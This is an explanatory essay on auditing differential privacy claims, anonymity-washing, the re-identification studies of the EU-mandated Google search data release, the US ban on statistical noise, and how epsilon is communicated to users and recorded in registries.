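*Debugging Differential Privacy* (Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues, 2022) audited a new training method called Backpropagation Clipping. Its designers had reported 98.9 percent accuracy on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.21 and δ = 10⁻⁵, a result about 30 times better than the previous state of the art.

Tramèr and colleagues made their canary by giving a digit the wrong label and drawing a checkerboard pattern in the corner. They chose the digit by trying 25 candidates in preliminary runs, and discarded all those models so that the selection couldn't bias the result. They then trained 100,000 models with the canary and 100,000 without it.

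Their attack guessed "with" for 4,922 of the first group and 174 of the second. At ε = 0.21, the first rate should have been at most about 1.2 times the second, but it was 28 times as high. They concluded with extremely high confidence that ε was above 2.79, more than ten times the stated value. They had trained so many models partly to raise this bound. Training about 1,000 would have been enough to refute the claim with 99 percent confidence, and would have taken a single graphics processor about eight hours.

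The cause was a common mistake. The code clipped each example's contribution after dividing it by the batch size, and then also divided the sensitivity by the batch size. With batches of 4,096, the noise was 4,096 times too small. The method's designers acknowledged the error and began adding the missing noise, which significantly reduces accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues say their analysis would have been much harder if the designers had not published their code.

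### Auditing with a single training run

It is impractical to train a large language model thousands of times just to test it. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) describes an audit that needs only one. The tester prepares many canaries and flips a coin for each to decide whether to include it in the training data. After training, the tester ranks the canaries by how well the model fits them, then guesses "in" for those at the top and "out" for those at the bottom. The tester may skip the uncertain ones in the middle.

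If ε is 1 and δ is zero, each guess is correct with probability at most 73.1 percent. Steinke and colleagues proved that the total number of correct guesses is limited as if each guess came from a separate experiment. A tester who makes 1,000 guesses should therefore get at most about 731 right, allowing for chance. If 800 are right, the tester can be 95 percent confident that ε is at least 1.25.

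The researchers tested the method on an image classifier with a proven ε of 4. They obtained a lower bound of 1.8 by watching every training step, and the canaries reduced accuracy by less than 5 percent. For some algorithms, the bound seems to stay below the true ε however many canaries the tester uses, so the large gap doesn't mean that the proof was too pessimistic. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) examines the method's theoretical limits.

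*Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) improves the canaries by mathematically adjusting pictures to make them easier to detect. At larger values of ε, these canaries gave lower bounds several times as high as random or mislabeled pictures did. At ε = 1, the improvement was less consistent, probably because the noise hid most traces of any canary.

Other researchers have improved the statistics. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) describes audits that test the whole curve of (ε, δ) pairs instead of a single point on it. The gain can be large. If the noise follows a bell curve, the two error rates give a lower bound on μ, the measure from Gaussian differential privacy:

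μ ≥ Φ⁻¹(TPR) − Φ⁻¹(FPR)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the bell-curve function Φ. In the earlier example with 1,000 models of each kind, the cautious rates of 0.369 and 0.0183 give a μ of at least 1.76, which corresponds to an ε of about 8.5 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The ordinary formula gave an ε of 3.0 for the same models.

The higher figure depends on the assumption about the noise, and a bug in the program could make that assumption wrong. Annamalai and colleagues ran into a related problem when they compared a model trained with shuffling to the curve for Poisson sampling. After training 1,000 models, they could tell that the program didn't match the curve, but they needed 10,000 to refute the stated ε of 1.

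Audits can also overstate the leakage. Steinke and colleagues calculated their bound for several numbers of guesses and reported the highest, which makes the result more likely to be inflated by chance. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (2026) repeated their experiment with a correction for this, and the bound fell by 34 percent at a proven ε of 1 and by 13 percent at 8. The bound from a later, stronger one-run method fell by about as much. These results assume the tester can observe the training. With access only to the finished model, one-run audits still give bounds far below the proven ε.

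### Audits of language models

For a language model, the tester has to write canaries as text, and the kind of text determines whose risk the audit measures. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) explains that a bizarre text stands out in training, so it shows roughly how exposed the most unusual person is. A text that resembles the rest of the data usually leaks less, but it is a better measure of the risk to typical users.

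The same work has a language model write the canaries at a high "temperature", a setting that makes it choose unlikely words more often. This automatically produces many unusual texts, which developers can read freely because they contain nobody's real data. A tester can also plant the same canary several times to check how well the model protects a secret that a small group shares. This avoids repeating a real user's text, which would expose that user to more risk. The work also adds a method for auditing artificial text by looking for traces of the canaries in what the model generates.

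*SnapAudit* (2025) covers systems that put private examples into a prompt and protect them with DP, as in the clinic that shows its chatbot old cases. It also converts error rates into μ and then into an ε for testers to compare with the stated one. These systems need no training, so testers can run one far more often than they could retrain a model.

### Why a passed audit proves little

An audit can disprove a stated ε but can never confirm it, because the DP guarantee covers every possible record, dataset and attack, and a tester can try only a few. If the mislabeled digit had failed to expose Backpropagation Clipping, the noise would still have been 4,096 times too small, and, as Tramèr and colleagues point out, the result would not have confirmed the model's privacy.

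Annamalai and colleagues provide a clear demonstration. They knew that the models in their tests used shuffling and that the stated ε was wrong, yet their weakest attacker found no violation. They also tested a faulty kind of shuffling, in which the program forms the batches first and then shuffles only their order. At a stated ε of 0.1, the true value was at least 1.0, but only their strongest attacker could detect this particular fault. (About 2.6 percent of the relevant files they found in public code did this, though in projects without DP.)

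Weak tests are especially misleading for defenses that have no formal guarantee, because no proof limits what they can leak. In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni and colleagues found that DP-SGD with an enormous ε beat five such defenses. Some of the defenses' original evaluations had used outdated attacks, and others had used a good attack but had not adapted it to the defense. Under stronger attacks, the defenses leaked much more, and their ranking changed completely.

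Suppose a company makes its model report every answer with the same confidence. An attack that looks for unusually high confidence will fail, and the company can truthfully publish that result. But an attacker who knows about the change could check whether the model correctly answers slightly altered copies of Anna's record, which it may do more reliably if it has memorized the original. *Technical Report for the Forgotten-by-Design Project* (2025) cites Aerni and colleagues as finding that flawed evaluations can underestimate leakage by orders of magnitude.

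A company could also run a weak audit, obtain a lower bound of 0.5 on ε and advertise a "measured ε of 0.5", even if the proven upper bound is 20 or there is no proof at all. Customers would probably read this as a limit on what an attacker can learn, but it only shows that the model leaks at least that much. To judge the figure, they would need to know which records the testers planted, how many models they trained, what the attacker could see and whether anyone had adapted the attack to the system.

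## Anonymity claims that have no formal guarantee

When a developer states a false ε, a tester can sometimes refute it. But many organizations that share or sell personal data state no ε and say only that the data is anonymous.

Lestyán, Letrone and colleagues (2025) define anonymity-washing, in their paper *Anonymity-washing*, as misrepresenting how anonymous "sanitized" personal data is. They reviewed legal cases, regulators' guidelines and technical documents, and attribute the problem to fragmented legal interpretations, technical misunderstandings and outdated official guidance. People who must anonymize data get little coherent help, so many rely on obsolete methods or on pseudonymization, which only replaces names with codes. If this is right, much anonymity-washing comes from confusion rather than deceit.

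Suppose Anna's clinic replaces her name with a code but leaves in her birth date, sex and postal code. Sánchez, Manzanares-Salor and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *Anonymous in Name Only*, cite an estimate that these three facts are enough to identify 87 percent of people in the United States. k-anonymity addresses this by making such facts less precise, or deleting records, until every combination occurs in at least k records. With k = 30, someone who knows those facts about Anna has at most a 1 in 30 chance of picking out her record. But if all 30 patients have diabetes, that person still learns her diagnosis. Unlike DP, k-anonymity also requires the clinic to decide in advance which facts an attacker might know, and if the clinic forgets one, the limit of 1 in 30 may not hold.

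### Similarity scores for synthetic data

Synthetic data consists of artificial records that a program generates after learning the patterns in real ones. A hospital could share the records of 10,000 invented patients in place of its real ones. Vendors often call such data anonymous because no record belongs to a real person, but a generator can memorize its training data, as a language model can.

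Many vendors check for this with similarity scores. They set aside some real records before training the generator. The software then measures how far each artificial record is from the nearest training record, and does the same for the set-aside records. The dataset passes if the artificial records are no closer to the training data than the set-aside ones are.

A score usually reduces all these distances to one figure, such as the average or the fifth percentile, which can hide a few very close matches. Suppose the hospital's 10,000 artificial patients include near-copies of its 100 most unusual real patients, each with the age changed by a year. A search for exact copies finds nothing. The fifth percentile is the distance of the 500th closest record, so it would be the same if those 100 records were somewhat farther from the real ones. The dataset can pass even though anyone who knows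 a patient with a rare disease could recognize that patient in the data.

Ganev and De Cristofaro (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics*, used similarity-based privacy scores to attack the data. The software computes these scores from real records, so each score reveals a little about those records. Roughly, an attacker who can request scores can find out how close a guess is to a real patient, adjust it and try again. With access only to a trained generator and its scores, Ganev and De Cristofaro reconstructed 78 to 100 percent of the outliers in the training data, using synthetic datasets that counted as private under these scores.

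Training the generator with DP did not stop the attack, because the scores still came from the raw data without noise. A vendor could therefore state a correct ε for its generator and then lose the protection by adding a privacy score.

The attack requires repeated access to the scores, so a hospital that releases one dataset and announces that the dataset passed is much less exposed. But its patients have to rely on a test that can miss the people most at risk.

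### InstaHide

*InstaHide* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2020) proposed a way for several organizations to train an image model together without showing each other their pictures. Each time the program uses a private picture, it makes a new blend of that picture and several others, some of which can come from a public collection, and then randomly flips the sign of each pixel value. The paper described the method as encryption with a "one-time secret key" and reported only a minor loss of accuracy, so it appeared to offer a much better trade-off between privacy and accuracy than DP-SGD.

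Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2021), in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, broke InstaHide, which encodes private pictures by blending them with others and flipping the signs of pixel values. Flipping signs hides little, because an attacker can ignore them and treat 0.3 and −0.3 as the same value. The researchers then trained a neural network to recognize when two blends contained the same private picture. Each private picture went into many blends, so they could group the blends and work out what each group had in common. InstaHide's designers had issued a public challenge with 5,000 encoded pictures made from 100 private ones, and the attack recovered recognizable versions of the originals.

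InstaHide won second place in the Bell Labs Prize in December 2020, after an attack on it had become public. Its designers had not stated a precise limit on what an attacker could learn, so it was hard to say in advance what would count as breaking it. DP-SGD at ε = 8 has a provable limit that auditors can test, though it may look weak beside a method that its designers call encryption.

### Google's search data

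In 2006, the internet company AOL published about 20 million search queries from around 650,000 users, with a code in place of each name. Journalists identified one woman from her searches, as d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues (2026) recount in *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised*.

Twenty years later, the European Union is using the Digital Markets Act to make Google give other search engines, including AI chatbots that search the web, data on what people search for, which results they see and which they click. Google must first anonymize the users' personal data. Rare queries are especially valuable to small search engines, which seldom receive them.

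Google's parent company, Alphabet, had offered such a dataset since 2024, using a form of k-anonymity. It released a query only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed exactly the same text in the previous 13 months. According to PPC Land's *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (2026), this threshold and a second one removed 90 to 100 percent of unique queries. Only one company licensed the dataset, and it acquired just a small sample.

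On July 16, 2026, the European Commission rejected Alphabet's method and specified its own. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* page outlines the main steps, and Sánchez and colleagues add details:

- Alphabet removes account names, IP addresses and exact times, but keeps the day of each search.
- It deletes any query that contains a rare term. Software looks for names, addresses, phone numbers and other identifiers, and treats the remaining words one by one. Each of these must be on a list of terms that at least 50 signed-in users have searched for in the past 13 months. A term stays on the list for five years.
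- It deletes unusually long queries, meaning those longer than 95 percent of the distinct queries in the same language in 2025. For English, the limit is 58 characters.
- It makes locations less precise until at least 1,000 signed-in users share the same location, language and type of device. If even the whole country has too few, it deletes the record.

Recipients must also keep the data separate from everything else they hold, and may not try to identify anyone. Independent auditors check them before they receive the data, again within six months, and then every year. The Commission relies on these rules to reduce the remaining risk to an "insignificant level".

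The Commission calls the last of the four steps k-anonymity and says that 95 percent of users will be in groups of at least 29,000. But k, like ε, means little unless we know what it covers, and these groups don't account for the text of the query. If Anna types something nobody else has ever typed, her record is unique even if 29,000 people share her location, language and device. The Commission argued that an attacker is unlikely to know the exact text someone typed. Alphabet's threshold of 30 applied to the whole query, so in that respect it was stricter than the Commission's threshold of 1,000.

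The European Commission said in its press release that the decision "ensures anonymisation of search data". It meant the anonymity of the people who search, not of the people they search for. If someone looks up the soccer player Kylian Mbappé, his name stays in the data, and a private person's name may stay too if enough people have looked it up. Talus (2026), who chairs the European Data Protection Board, had written in May that the draft measures might not be enough for anonymization in other cases.

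### Starting from the queries

Sánchez and colleagues tested the final measures on six months of data from Ireland and Spain. Of 4.87 billion Irish search records, 44 percent had a combination of query, day, location, language and device that occurred only once.

A unique record doesn't necessarily reveal who typed it, so the researchers looked for queries in which people had named themselves. They searched the Spanish data for the equivalents of "my name" and got 421,314 records. They had Google's AI model Gemini rank these by the rarity of the names, then looked up the top 100 by hand. They identified around a dozen people by matching the name and province with public sources. One was a lawyer who had written that she had suffered mistreatment. They then had Gemini rank the records again, favoring queries about health, and identified a man working in national defense who had asked whether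 he had anxiety. All the experiments of this kind cost less than $50.

The filter was supposed to delete queries with such rare names. But a name detector can easily miss a name like Rose Baker in a hastily typed query, and "rose" and "baker" are both common enough to be on the list. Phone numbers got through when people typed them in groups of three digits, and email addresses got through when people wrote "at" or put spaces around the @ sign.

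In Ireland, the researchers used Eircodes, postal codes that each identify a single address. They looked for people who had repeatedly asked for directions from the same private home. In one case, they linked five searches made between March and August, found that a family company had been registered at the house, and identified its manager. The searches revealed the towns, hotel and business park he had planned to visit.

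One of their examples is less convincing. All of the roughly 50 unique Icelandic queries from Ireland in March fell on a single day, and they concluded that one traveler had probably typed them. They understood the 1,000-user rule to ignore the date, but d'Entremont and colleagues describe it as applying to each day separately, and in August found no daily group with fewer than 1,245 sets of searches. If the rule does apply daily, that day in March may have been the only one with enough users for Alphabet to release the Icelandic queries, and many different people could have typed them.

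Sánchez and colleagues also describe an attack on a specific person. Google allows four accounts per phone number, so someone with 13 phone numbers could open 52 accounts and search for the target's home address from all of them. That would put the address on the list of permitted terms for five years, and queries containing it, including the target's own, would then begin to appear in the data. The Commission doubted that the fake accounts would get past Google's filters, and neither research team tried the attack.

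### Starting from the people

d'Entremont and colleagues worked in the opposite direction. Between October 19 and November 9, 2026, they tried to find the searches of 98,501 named people in six countries, many of them speakers at conferences or participants in other public events. They mostly used AI models to build a profile of each person from public sources and to look for searches that fitted it. A conference speaker from a small town might, for example, look up the opening hours of the library back home.

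The researchers sent 1,972 suspected matches to Alphabet, which compared them with the names on the users' accounts. Of these, 93 were right, 1,118 were wrong and 761 were unclear. The correct matches amounted to 0.094 percent of the people the researchers had targeted. Each one took about three hours of work, worth around €105, and they thought this cost was too low to deter an attacker. In a typical success, they linked only one set of at most three searches to the right person.

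To judge whether 0.094 percent was a small risk, they had calculated a threshold before the test. They started from 5 percent, the strictest limit that they had found in existing standards for data that isn't public. They assumed a 30 percent chance that a recipient would deliberately attack the data despite the contract, and a 12.6 percent chance of a data breach. If V is the share of people whom an attacker can identify, then

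1 − (1 − 0.3V)(1 − 0.126V) ≤ 0.05

and V can be at most 11.9 percent. They then lowered this limit to allow for errors in the data and for imperfect checking of matches, and again on the assumption that five teams would attack independently. The result was 0.47 percent for any one team. Their own rate was a fifth of that, so they judged the risk of identification insignificant.

This conclusion depends on their assumptions. If all 761 unclear matches were correct, the rate would be 0.87 percent, well above the threshold, though they consider that unrealistic. One Belgian region exceeded the threshold even without the unclear matches. An "insignificant" 0.47 percent of the 458 million people in the countries concerned would also be more than two million people.

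### Why the two studies disagree

| | Sánchez and colleagues | d'Entremont and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main test | 100 queries with the rarest names, out of 421,314 with "my name" | 98,501 people with public profiles |
| People identified | About a dozen | 93 |
| Who checked the matches | The researchers, using public sources | Alphabet, using account names |
| Alphabet's support | Data access, technical resources and expenses | Funding, data access and checking of matches |
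| Conclusion | The data is not anonymous | The risk of identification is insignificant |

The two studies differ most in what they looked for. D'Entremont and colleagues assumed that some names and addresses would get past the filter and deliberately did not use them, while most of Sánchez and colleagues' evidence consists of such leaks. D'Entremont's team also tried starting from the queries, but investigated only 24 cases. Two led to suspected matches, which nobody checked because Alphabet accepted only batches of at least ten.

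The two success rates therefore aren't comparable. Sánchez and colleagues identified more than 10 percent of the people behind their 100 queries, but they picked those queries from the top of a ranked list, so their rate doesn't measure the risk to an ordinary user. The 0.094 percent figure is an average, and it is a poor guide to the risk for someone who has typed their own full name and a medical question. The Commission made a similar mistake when it argued that assuming a name in a query belongs to the searcher would be wrong more than 99 percent of the time. That may be true across all queries that contain names, but it is unlikely to hold for those that begin "my name is".

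D'Entremont's team had the better way of checking matches. Most of their suspected matches were wrong, which is a reason for caution about any match that nobody has compared with the account. But most of Sánchez and colleagues' identifications are probably correct, because a rare full name, typed by someone in the right province who calls it their own, is much stronger evidence than a search that fits a speaker's profile.

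They also apply different standards. Sánchez and colleagues require anonymization to prevent anyone from identifying any record with certainty, and they hold that a contract can't make up for a failure to do so, since it doesn't stop a thief or a dishonest employee. D'Entremont and colleagues require the risk of identification to be insignificant in practice, taking contracts and audits into account.

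Alphabet's involvement doesn't explain the disagreement, because it supported both studies. Alphabet opposed the decision, so evidence of leaks was in its interest, but d'Entremont and colleagues' main result went against that interest. They state that Alphabet's only role in their study was to check the matches. Alphabet's conduct elsewhere is still a reason for caution. According to PPC Land, it contacted more than 60 outside parties during the Commission's consultation on the draft, and confirmed that it had paid several respondents for taking part. The two research teams also had an earlier connection, since an author from each had co-written *Search Data, Privacy, and the Limits of Heuristics* (Lison, Sánchez and Stalla-Bourdillon), which criticized the draft.

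The findings are compatible, because most people would be hard to find in this data while some who typed their own name or address are easy to find. Those easy cases are enough to refute the statement that the decision "ensures" anonymity, although a claim of low average risk could still hold. D'Entremont and colleagues themselves conclude that the measures don't clearly meet all the European criteria for anonymous data and that they leave people named in queries exposed. In one query from Spain, a woman gave her boyfriend's full name and asked where she could see him. Sánchez and colleagues found the boyfriend, though they couldn't identify the woman.

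Google sued the Commission on September 29 and asked the court to suspend the order, as The News International reported in *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026). *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes a company statement objecting to sharing search history "without sufficient anonymization". The evidence supports that objection, but Google's own anonymization method would have withheld nearly all the rare queries, which would also have protected its lead over its rivals.

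### The US ban on added noise

The Commission chose a method without random noise. In the United States, the Secretary of Commerce has prohibited noise in all statistics from the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis.

Desfontaines's *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* reproduces the main clauses of the June 4, 2026 order. The agencies should preferably protect people by "coarsening", which means rounding figures, combining groups or publishing ranges. They may suppress figures only as a "last resort", when coarsening is illegal or would make the statistics much less accurate or usable. Under the order, "noise infusion shall not be used for any statistical product." The order gives "accurate and objective information" as the department's primary objective and calls noise inconsistent with its policies. It doesn't override any law, so the agencies must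 still keep individual answers confidential.

The ban affects much more than differential privacy. *An American privacy emergency* (Dwork, 2026), a post that many other researchers in the field cosigned, notes that the ban also covers swapping, which the Census Bureau had used in the census since 1990. The Bureau had added noise to its workforce statistics since 2002 and used DP for commuting data since 2008. It had planned to use DP again for the 2030 census.

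The best argument for the order is accuracy. Desfontaines acknowledges that the 2020 census figures were less accurate than those of 2010, and that the errors became impossible to ignore. Demographers and other researchers were angry, and a government might reasonably want to publish figures without random alterations.

Supporters have also made a different argument. Dwork quotes the Center for Renewing America, an organization founded by the White House budget director, Russell Vought, which complained that under DP, even if the census asked about citizenship, "it will be impossible to ascertain the status of individuals". This is a strange objection to DP, because US law makes it a crime for the Bureau to publish data that identifies anyone's answers. Dwork and her cosigners conclude that political interest rather than scientific merit is behind the order, and that the department bypassed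 legally required procedures.

They also argue that coarsening can fail to keep data confidential, and give an example of a county with two towns. Each town has one brewery and one bottling company, so the agency publishes only totals that combine two companies. Suppose these are the numbers of employees:

| Total | Employees |
|---|---|
| Both companies in North Bend | 17 |
| Both companies in South Bend | 28 |
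| Both breweries | 32 |
| Both bottling companies | 13 |
| The two publicly owned companies (North Bend's brewery and South Bend's bottling company) | 20 |

Adding 17 and 20 counts the employees of North Bend's brewery twice and those of each bottling company once. Subtracting 13 removes the bottling companies' employees and leaves 24, so the brewery has 12 employees. The other three companies' figures can then be calculated. If the agency had added a few employees' worth of noise to each total, the same calculation would give only a rough estimate.

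An agency can avoid this by publishing fewer totals or using larger groups, but the statistics then become less useful. Desfontaines expects future releases to be either much less useful than past ones or very unsafe. He recalls that the Census Bureau adopted DP after discovering that outsiders could reconstruct individual records from published tables. Of the methods that prevented this, DP preserved the most useful data. The conflict between detail and confidentiality remains under the ban, which takes away the best tool for managing it.

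Dwork published the post on July 2, four weeks after the order, to urge other scientists to speak out. If the ban stands, the public will also lose a way to check the Bureau's promises. Outsiders could recalculate the ε for the 2020 census and object that it was very large, but rounded tables have no ε to check.

### Who has to prove what

Cyffers argues that an organization that chooses a method without DP should have to show that the method protects people. If it switches to similarity scores or a list of common words, it still has to judge the risk, but it no longer has to state a number that people can criticize.

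Those who favor contextual risk assessment reply that formal guarantees answer too broad a question. DP limits what even an attacker with unlimited knowledge and computing power could learn, while regulators usually ask what someone is reasonably likely to do. D'Entremont and colleagues express the risk as a product:

risk = probability of an attack × probability that the attack succeeds

Contracts, audits and locked-down computers reduce the first factor, and altering the data reduces the second. An assessment that leaves out these controls will overstate the danger. On this view, no useful dataset is free of risk, so the task is to measure the risk and keep it acceptably low.

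They are also right that requiring differential privacy would have meant giving up most of what the Commission wanted to share. Google's rivals want the text of rare queries, and a differentially private release with a small ε and δ could hardly include a query that only one person had typed. Central differential privacy also depends on contracts and secured computers, because somebody has to guard the raw data.

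But the first factor is very hard to measure. D'Entremont and colleagues took their 30 percent chance of a deliberate attack from earlier guidance and their breach rate from American health organizations. They regard both figures as cautious, but nobody has observed how search companies will behave with this dataset over five years. The second factor depends on which attacks the testers try. They tested one kind thoroughly and got 0.094 percent, while Sánchez and colleagues found an attack that takes less effort. A proven bound at a small ε would have covered both attacks.

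The contextual approach can still meet Cyffers's demand if the organization publishes its evidence. D'Entremont and colleagues set their threshold in advance, explained where it came from and reported the results that went against them, so readers who disagree can redo the calculation. The Commission has disclosed much less. According to Sánchez and colleagues, it took its definition of an acceptable risk from a single expert's report but released neither the report nor the expert's name, and never stated how large a "residual" or "insignificant" risk could be.

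## What people are told, and what standards and law require

The researchers who tested Google's search data had billions of records to study, but the people who typed the searches usually have only a sentence or two in a privacy notice to judge how well a company protects them.

### What people understand

In a 2021 study, Rachel Cummings, Gabriel Kaptchuk and Elissa Redmiles surveyed 2,424 people about differential privacy. People cared about the kinds of leaks it limits, and were more willing to share data when those leaks were less likely. But the descriptions organizations used set people's expectations haphazardly, and those expectations could be wrong for a particular system. For example, someone who reads that a company "adds noise" to their data may assume that its employees can't see the original, which is true of local DP but not central DP. Dibia and colleagues cite the study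 as evidence that written descriptions don't convey the guarantees to users.

Smart and colleagues tested whether a company could collect more data by hiding a weak ε behind a reassuring explanation, which is the fear behind the term "privacy theater". In large online surveys, they asked people whether they would share their browsing history. The explanations had little effect, and most people had made up their minds before they learned about the privacy protection. If people decide that early, a reassuring description won't persuade many of them to share, but weak protection won't deter many either.

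In *What Are the Chances?*, Nanayakkara, Smart and colleagues (2023) tested whether people do better when they learn what ε means for them. The 963 participants, all in the United States, imagined that their employer was asking everyone on their team whether the manager supported them adequately. In this scenario, they wanted to answer "no" but feared that the manager would retaliate. The company would add noise to the number of "no" answers before reporting it to the manager.

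The researchers assumed the worst case, in which the manager knows that everyone else will answer "yes" and thinks the participant is equally likely to give either answer. The true count is then 0 or 1, and he guesses whichever is closer to the reported number. For each ε, the researchers calculated how many of 100 possible reports would make him guess "no":

| ε | If the participant doesn't answer "no" | If the participant answers "no" | Most certain the manager can become |
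|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48 | 52 | 52.5% |
| 0.5 | 39 | 61 | 62% |
| 2 | 18 | 82 | 88% |
| 4 | 7 | 93 | 98% |

One group of participants read the two middle figures for one value of ε as a sentence. A second group read the same sentence and also saw the figures as a grid of icons. A third saw five sample reports for each choice instead of the odds. One comparison group learned of no privacy protection, and the other read a standard description of DP that didn't mention ε.

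(The last column, which participants didn't see, follows from the definition. The odds describe how often the manager guesses right, which is easy to confuse with how sure he can be. At ε = 2, he is right 82 percent of the time if the participant answers "no", but half of the possible reports would make him 88 percent sure.)

Explaining the odds worked much better than showing sample reports. Participants had to say whether answering "no" made the manager more likely to suspect them, and whether it more than doubled that likelihood. The odds of a higher score were 4.7 times as great for people who read the odds in a sentence as for those who saw sample reports, and 7.6 times as great for those who also saw icons. Compared with the standard description, explaining the odds, with or without icons, also made people more likely to feel they had enough information to decide.

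But none of the explanations made people feel they understood the protection better than the standard description did. The standard description leaves out the number that determines how strong the protection is, and readers apparently didn't feel they needed it.

People were also less willing to share their answer when ε was higher. The odds of sharing fell by about 19 percent for each increase of 1 in ε, and so by more than half between ε = 0.1 and ε = 4. People who learned about ε in any form were more willing to share than those who read the standard description. For those who saw ε explained as odds in a sentence, the odds of sharing were more than twice as high as for the standard description.

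The standard description seems to have persuaded hardly anyone. The survey compared each explanation with both comparison groups, and dividing one result by the other suggests that people who read the standard description were slightly less willing to share than people who learned of no protection. The gap could be due to chance. This fits Smart and colleagues' finding that a general assurance has little effect. The survey avoided the term "differential privacy" so that nobody would look it up, so it didn't measure the effect of the name itself.

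People who saw the sample reports did worst on the questions about risk, worse even than those who learned of no protection, but were the most willing to share. Their odds of sharing were nearly four times as high as with the standard description. An employer that wanted as many answers as possible would therefore have a reason to use sample reports, even though people who saw them understood the risk least.

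Participants made these decisions about an imaginary manager and typically spent about ten minutes on the survey, far longer than most people spend on a consent screen. The example also involves only one yes-or-no question in one report. A company that collects data every day would have to calculate the odds for everything it collects from a person, and those odds would look much worse.

### Who gains from a vague claim

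Companies give general assurances, even if these hardly persuade users, partly because staying silent about ε lets them avoid an unpleasant choice. A small ε makes a product less accurate, and a large one invites criticism, as Apple found when researchers extracted its undisclosed parameters.

The survey suggests that a company with an ε of 0.5 could gain users' trust by explaining it. A company with an ε of 15 would have to tell the participant in the example that more than 99.9 percent of possible reports would expose them. Users could protect themselves by treating a company's silence about ε as a bad sign, but only if they knew that ε existed.

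A company that protects privacy carefully may also gain nothing by it. Dwork and colleagues argue that disclosing ε would let people compare companies and so pressure them to reduce privacy losses. Without disclosure, outsiders can't tell a company that accepts a less accurate product to get ε = 1 from a rival with ε = 15.

Privacy claims also have audiences other than users. The European Union's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), doesn't apply to anonymous data. PPC Land's *EDPB replaces 2014 anonymity test with 3 part framework for ad data* (2026) notes that this gives advertising companies a strong commercial incentive to show that their data is anonymous.

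Companies may benefit from using privacy technology even when the law still applies. *Less permission, more math* (Rijo, 2026) reports on a guide from IAB Europe, an advertising industry association that wants regulators to treat the use of such technology as a reason for lower fines. The association also wants regulators to consider it when deciding whether a company has a "legitimate interest", which can allow the company to process personal data without consent.

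Regulators have good reason to give companies credit for using differential privacy. Protecting privacy costs money and reduces accuracy, so companies will do more of it if they get credit. But if regulators gave the same credit for any use of differential privacy, a company could get it with an ε so large that its users gained almost no protection. To reward actual protection, regulators would have to examine ε, the privacy unit and what the guarantee covers.

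### When a vague claim becomes deceptive

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers. Under its long-standing policy, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and matters to their decisions. Leaving out an important fact can be enough. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone, so it doesn't have to tell dishonest companies from careless ones.

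The FTC has applied the rule to claims of anonymity. In 2024, it accused the antivirus company Avast of telling users that it would share their data only in anonymous and aggregate form, while a subsidiary sold detailed browsing records with a unique identifier for each browser. Avast agreed to pay $16.5 million. European regulators also punish such false claims. *Who Can Defend Your Anonymised Data?* (Hennis, 2026) reports that Italy fined the health-data company IQVIA €7 million over "anonymised" data that was not anonymous.

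The same test can be applied to claims about differential privacy. These examples are hypothetical, and the last column gives a plain reading of the rule, since a regulator would have to consider everything that the company told its users:

| Claim | Facts | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| "We use differential privacy" | ε is 15 per user | True but vague |
| "Differential privacy protects your chats" | It covers only the trained model, and staff can read the chats | Likely to mislead |
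| "Our ε is 3" | The program shuffles its data, and ε is above 12 | False |
| "Nobody can find out whether you are ill" | ε is 0.1 per user | False, because other people's data may reveal it |

The first claim is the hardest to judge. It would be deceptive if reasonable people took it to mean that the protection is strong, and a survey like the one from 2021 could help establish whether they do. The company might cite Smart and colleagues to argue that privacy claims hardly influence anyone. That argument would probably fail, because the FTC presumes that a company's express claims matter to consumers.

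The third claim is the easiest to disprove, because a privacy audit can refute it. A company that states no ε gives auditors no value to refute, so it takes less legal risk than one that publishes an incorrect ε. Laws against deception therefore do little to encourage disclosure, and may discourage it.

### Registries of deployments

Dwork and colleagues proposed a public Epsilon Registry in 2019 so that organizations would learn from each other and face outside pressure. In interviews at seven organizations, they had found little collaboration or information sharing about how to choose ε.

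They also explained why a registry that listed only ε would be inadequate. Suppose someone wants to know how many people in a database floss regularly. One algorithm publishes each person's name and flossing habits, another publishes only the total, and both add almost no noise. Both can have the same enormous ε, even though the first exposes everybody and the second usually exposes nobody.

Several people have since tried to build such a registry. Damien Desfontaines has kept a list of real-world uses in a blog post since 2021, but he maintains it alone and the entries are brief. In spring 2024, the privacy company Oblivious began a registry that it planned to develop further with OpenDP, an open-source project at Harvard. The registry launched in September 2025, with a proposal that NIST host it.

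The lead researcher of the survey about the manager also worked on this effort. In their 2025 study, Nanayakkara and colleagues designed a more detailed prototype and filled it with 21 deployments described in papers, blog posts and other public documents. They cite a survey by Khavkin and Toch that found at least 42 in such sources. Neither figure includes systems their owners have never described publicly.

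Nanayakkara and colleagues suggest three tiers of disclosure, so that organizations can start with little effort:

| Tier | What the organization discloses |
|---|---|
| 1 | The name, publisher, purpose, year, region and sector |
| 2 | Also ε and δ, the privacy unit, the version of DP, whether it is central or local, and whether there will be one release or many |
| 3 | Also how privacy loss adds up and when the budget resets, whom users have to trust, which figures have no noise, and exactly how neighboring datasets differ |

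The tiers make it easier for companies to join a differential privacy registry, but a company could join at tier 1 without disclosing anything about the strength of its protection. Tier 2 would reveal a per-record privacy unit and show that the company collects data repeatedly, but only tier 3 would require the company to state that it refills the privacy budget every day. If the registry displayed all three tiers alike, a company would get credit for openness it hadn't earned.

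The researchers had 16 practitioners try the prototype. The practitioners were enthusiastic, and thought it could also help them explain DP to others, such as their legal teams. When asked to plan a new deployment, they based their choices on similar deployments in the registry, though they disagreed about what made a deployment similar.

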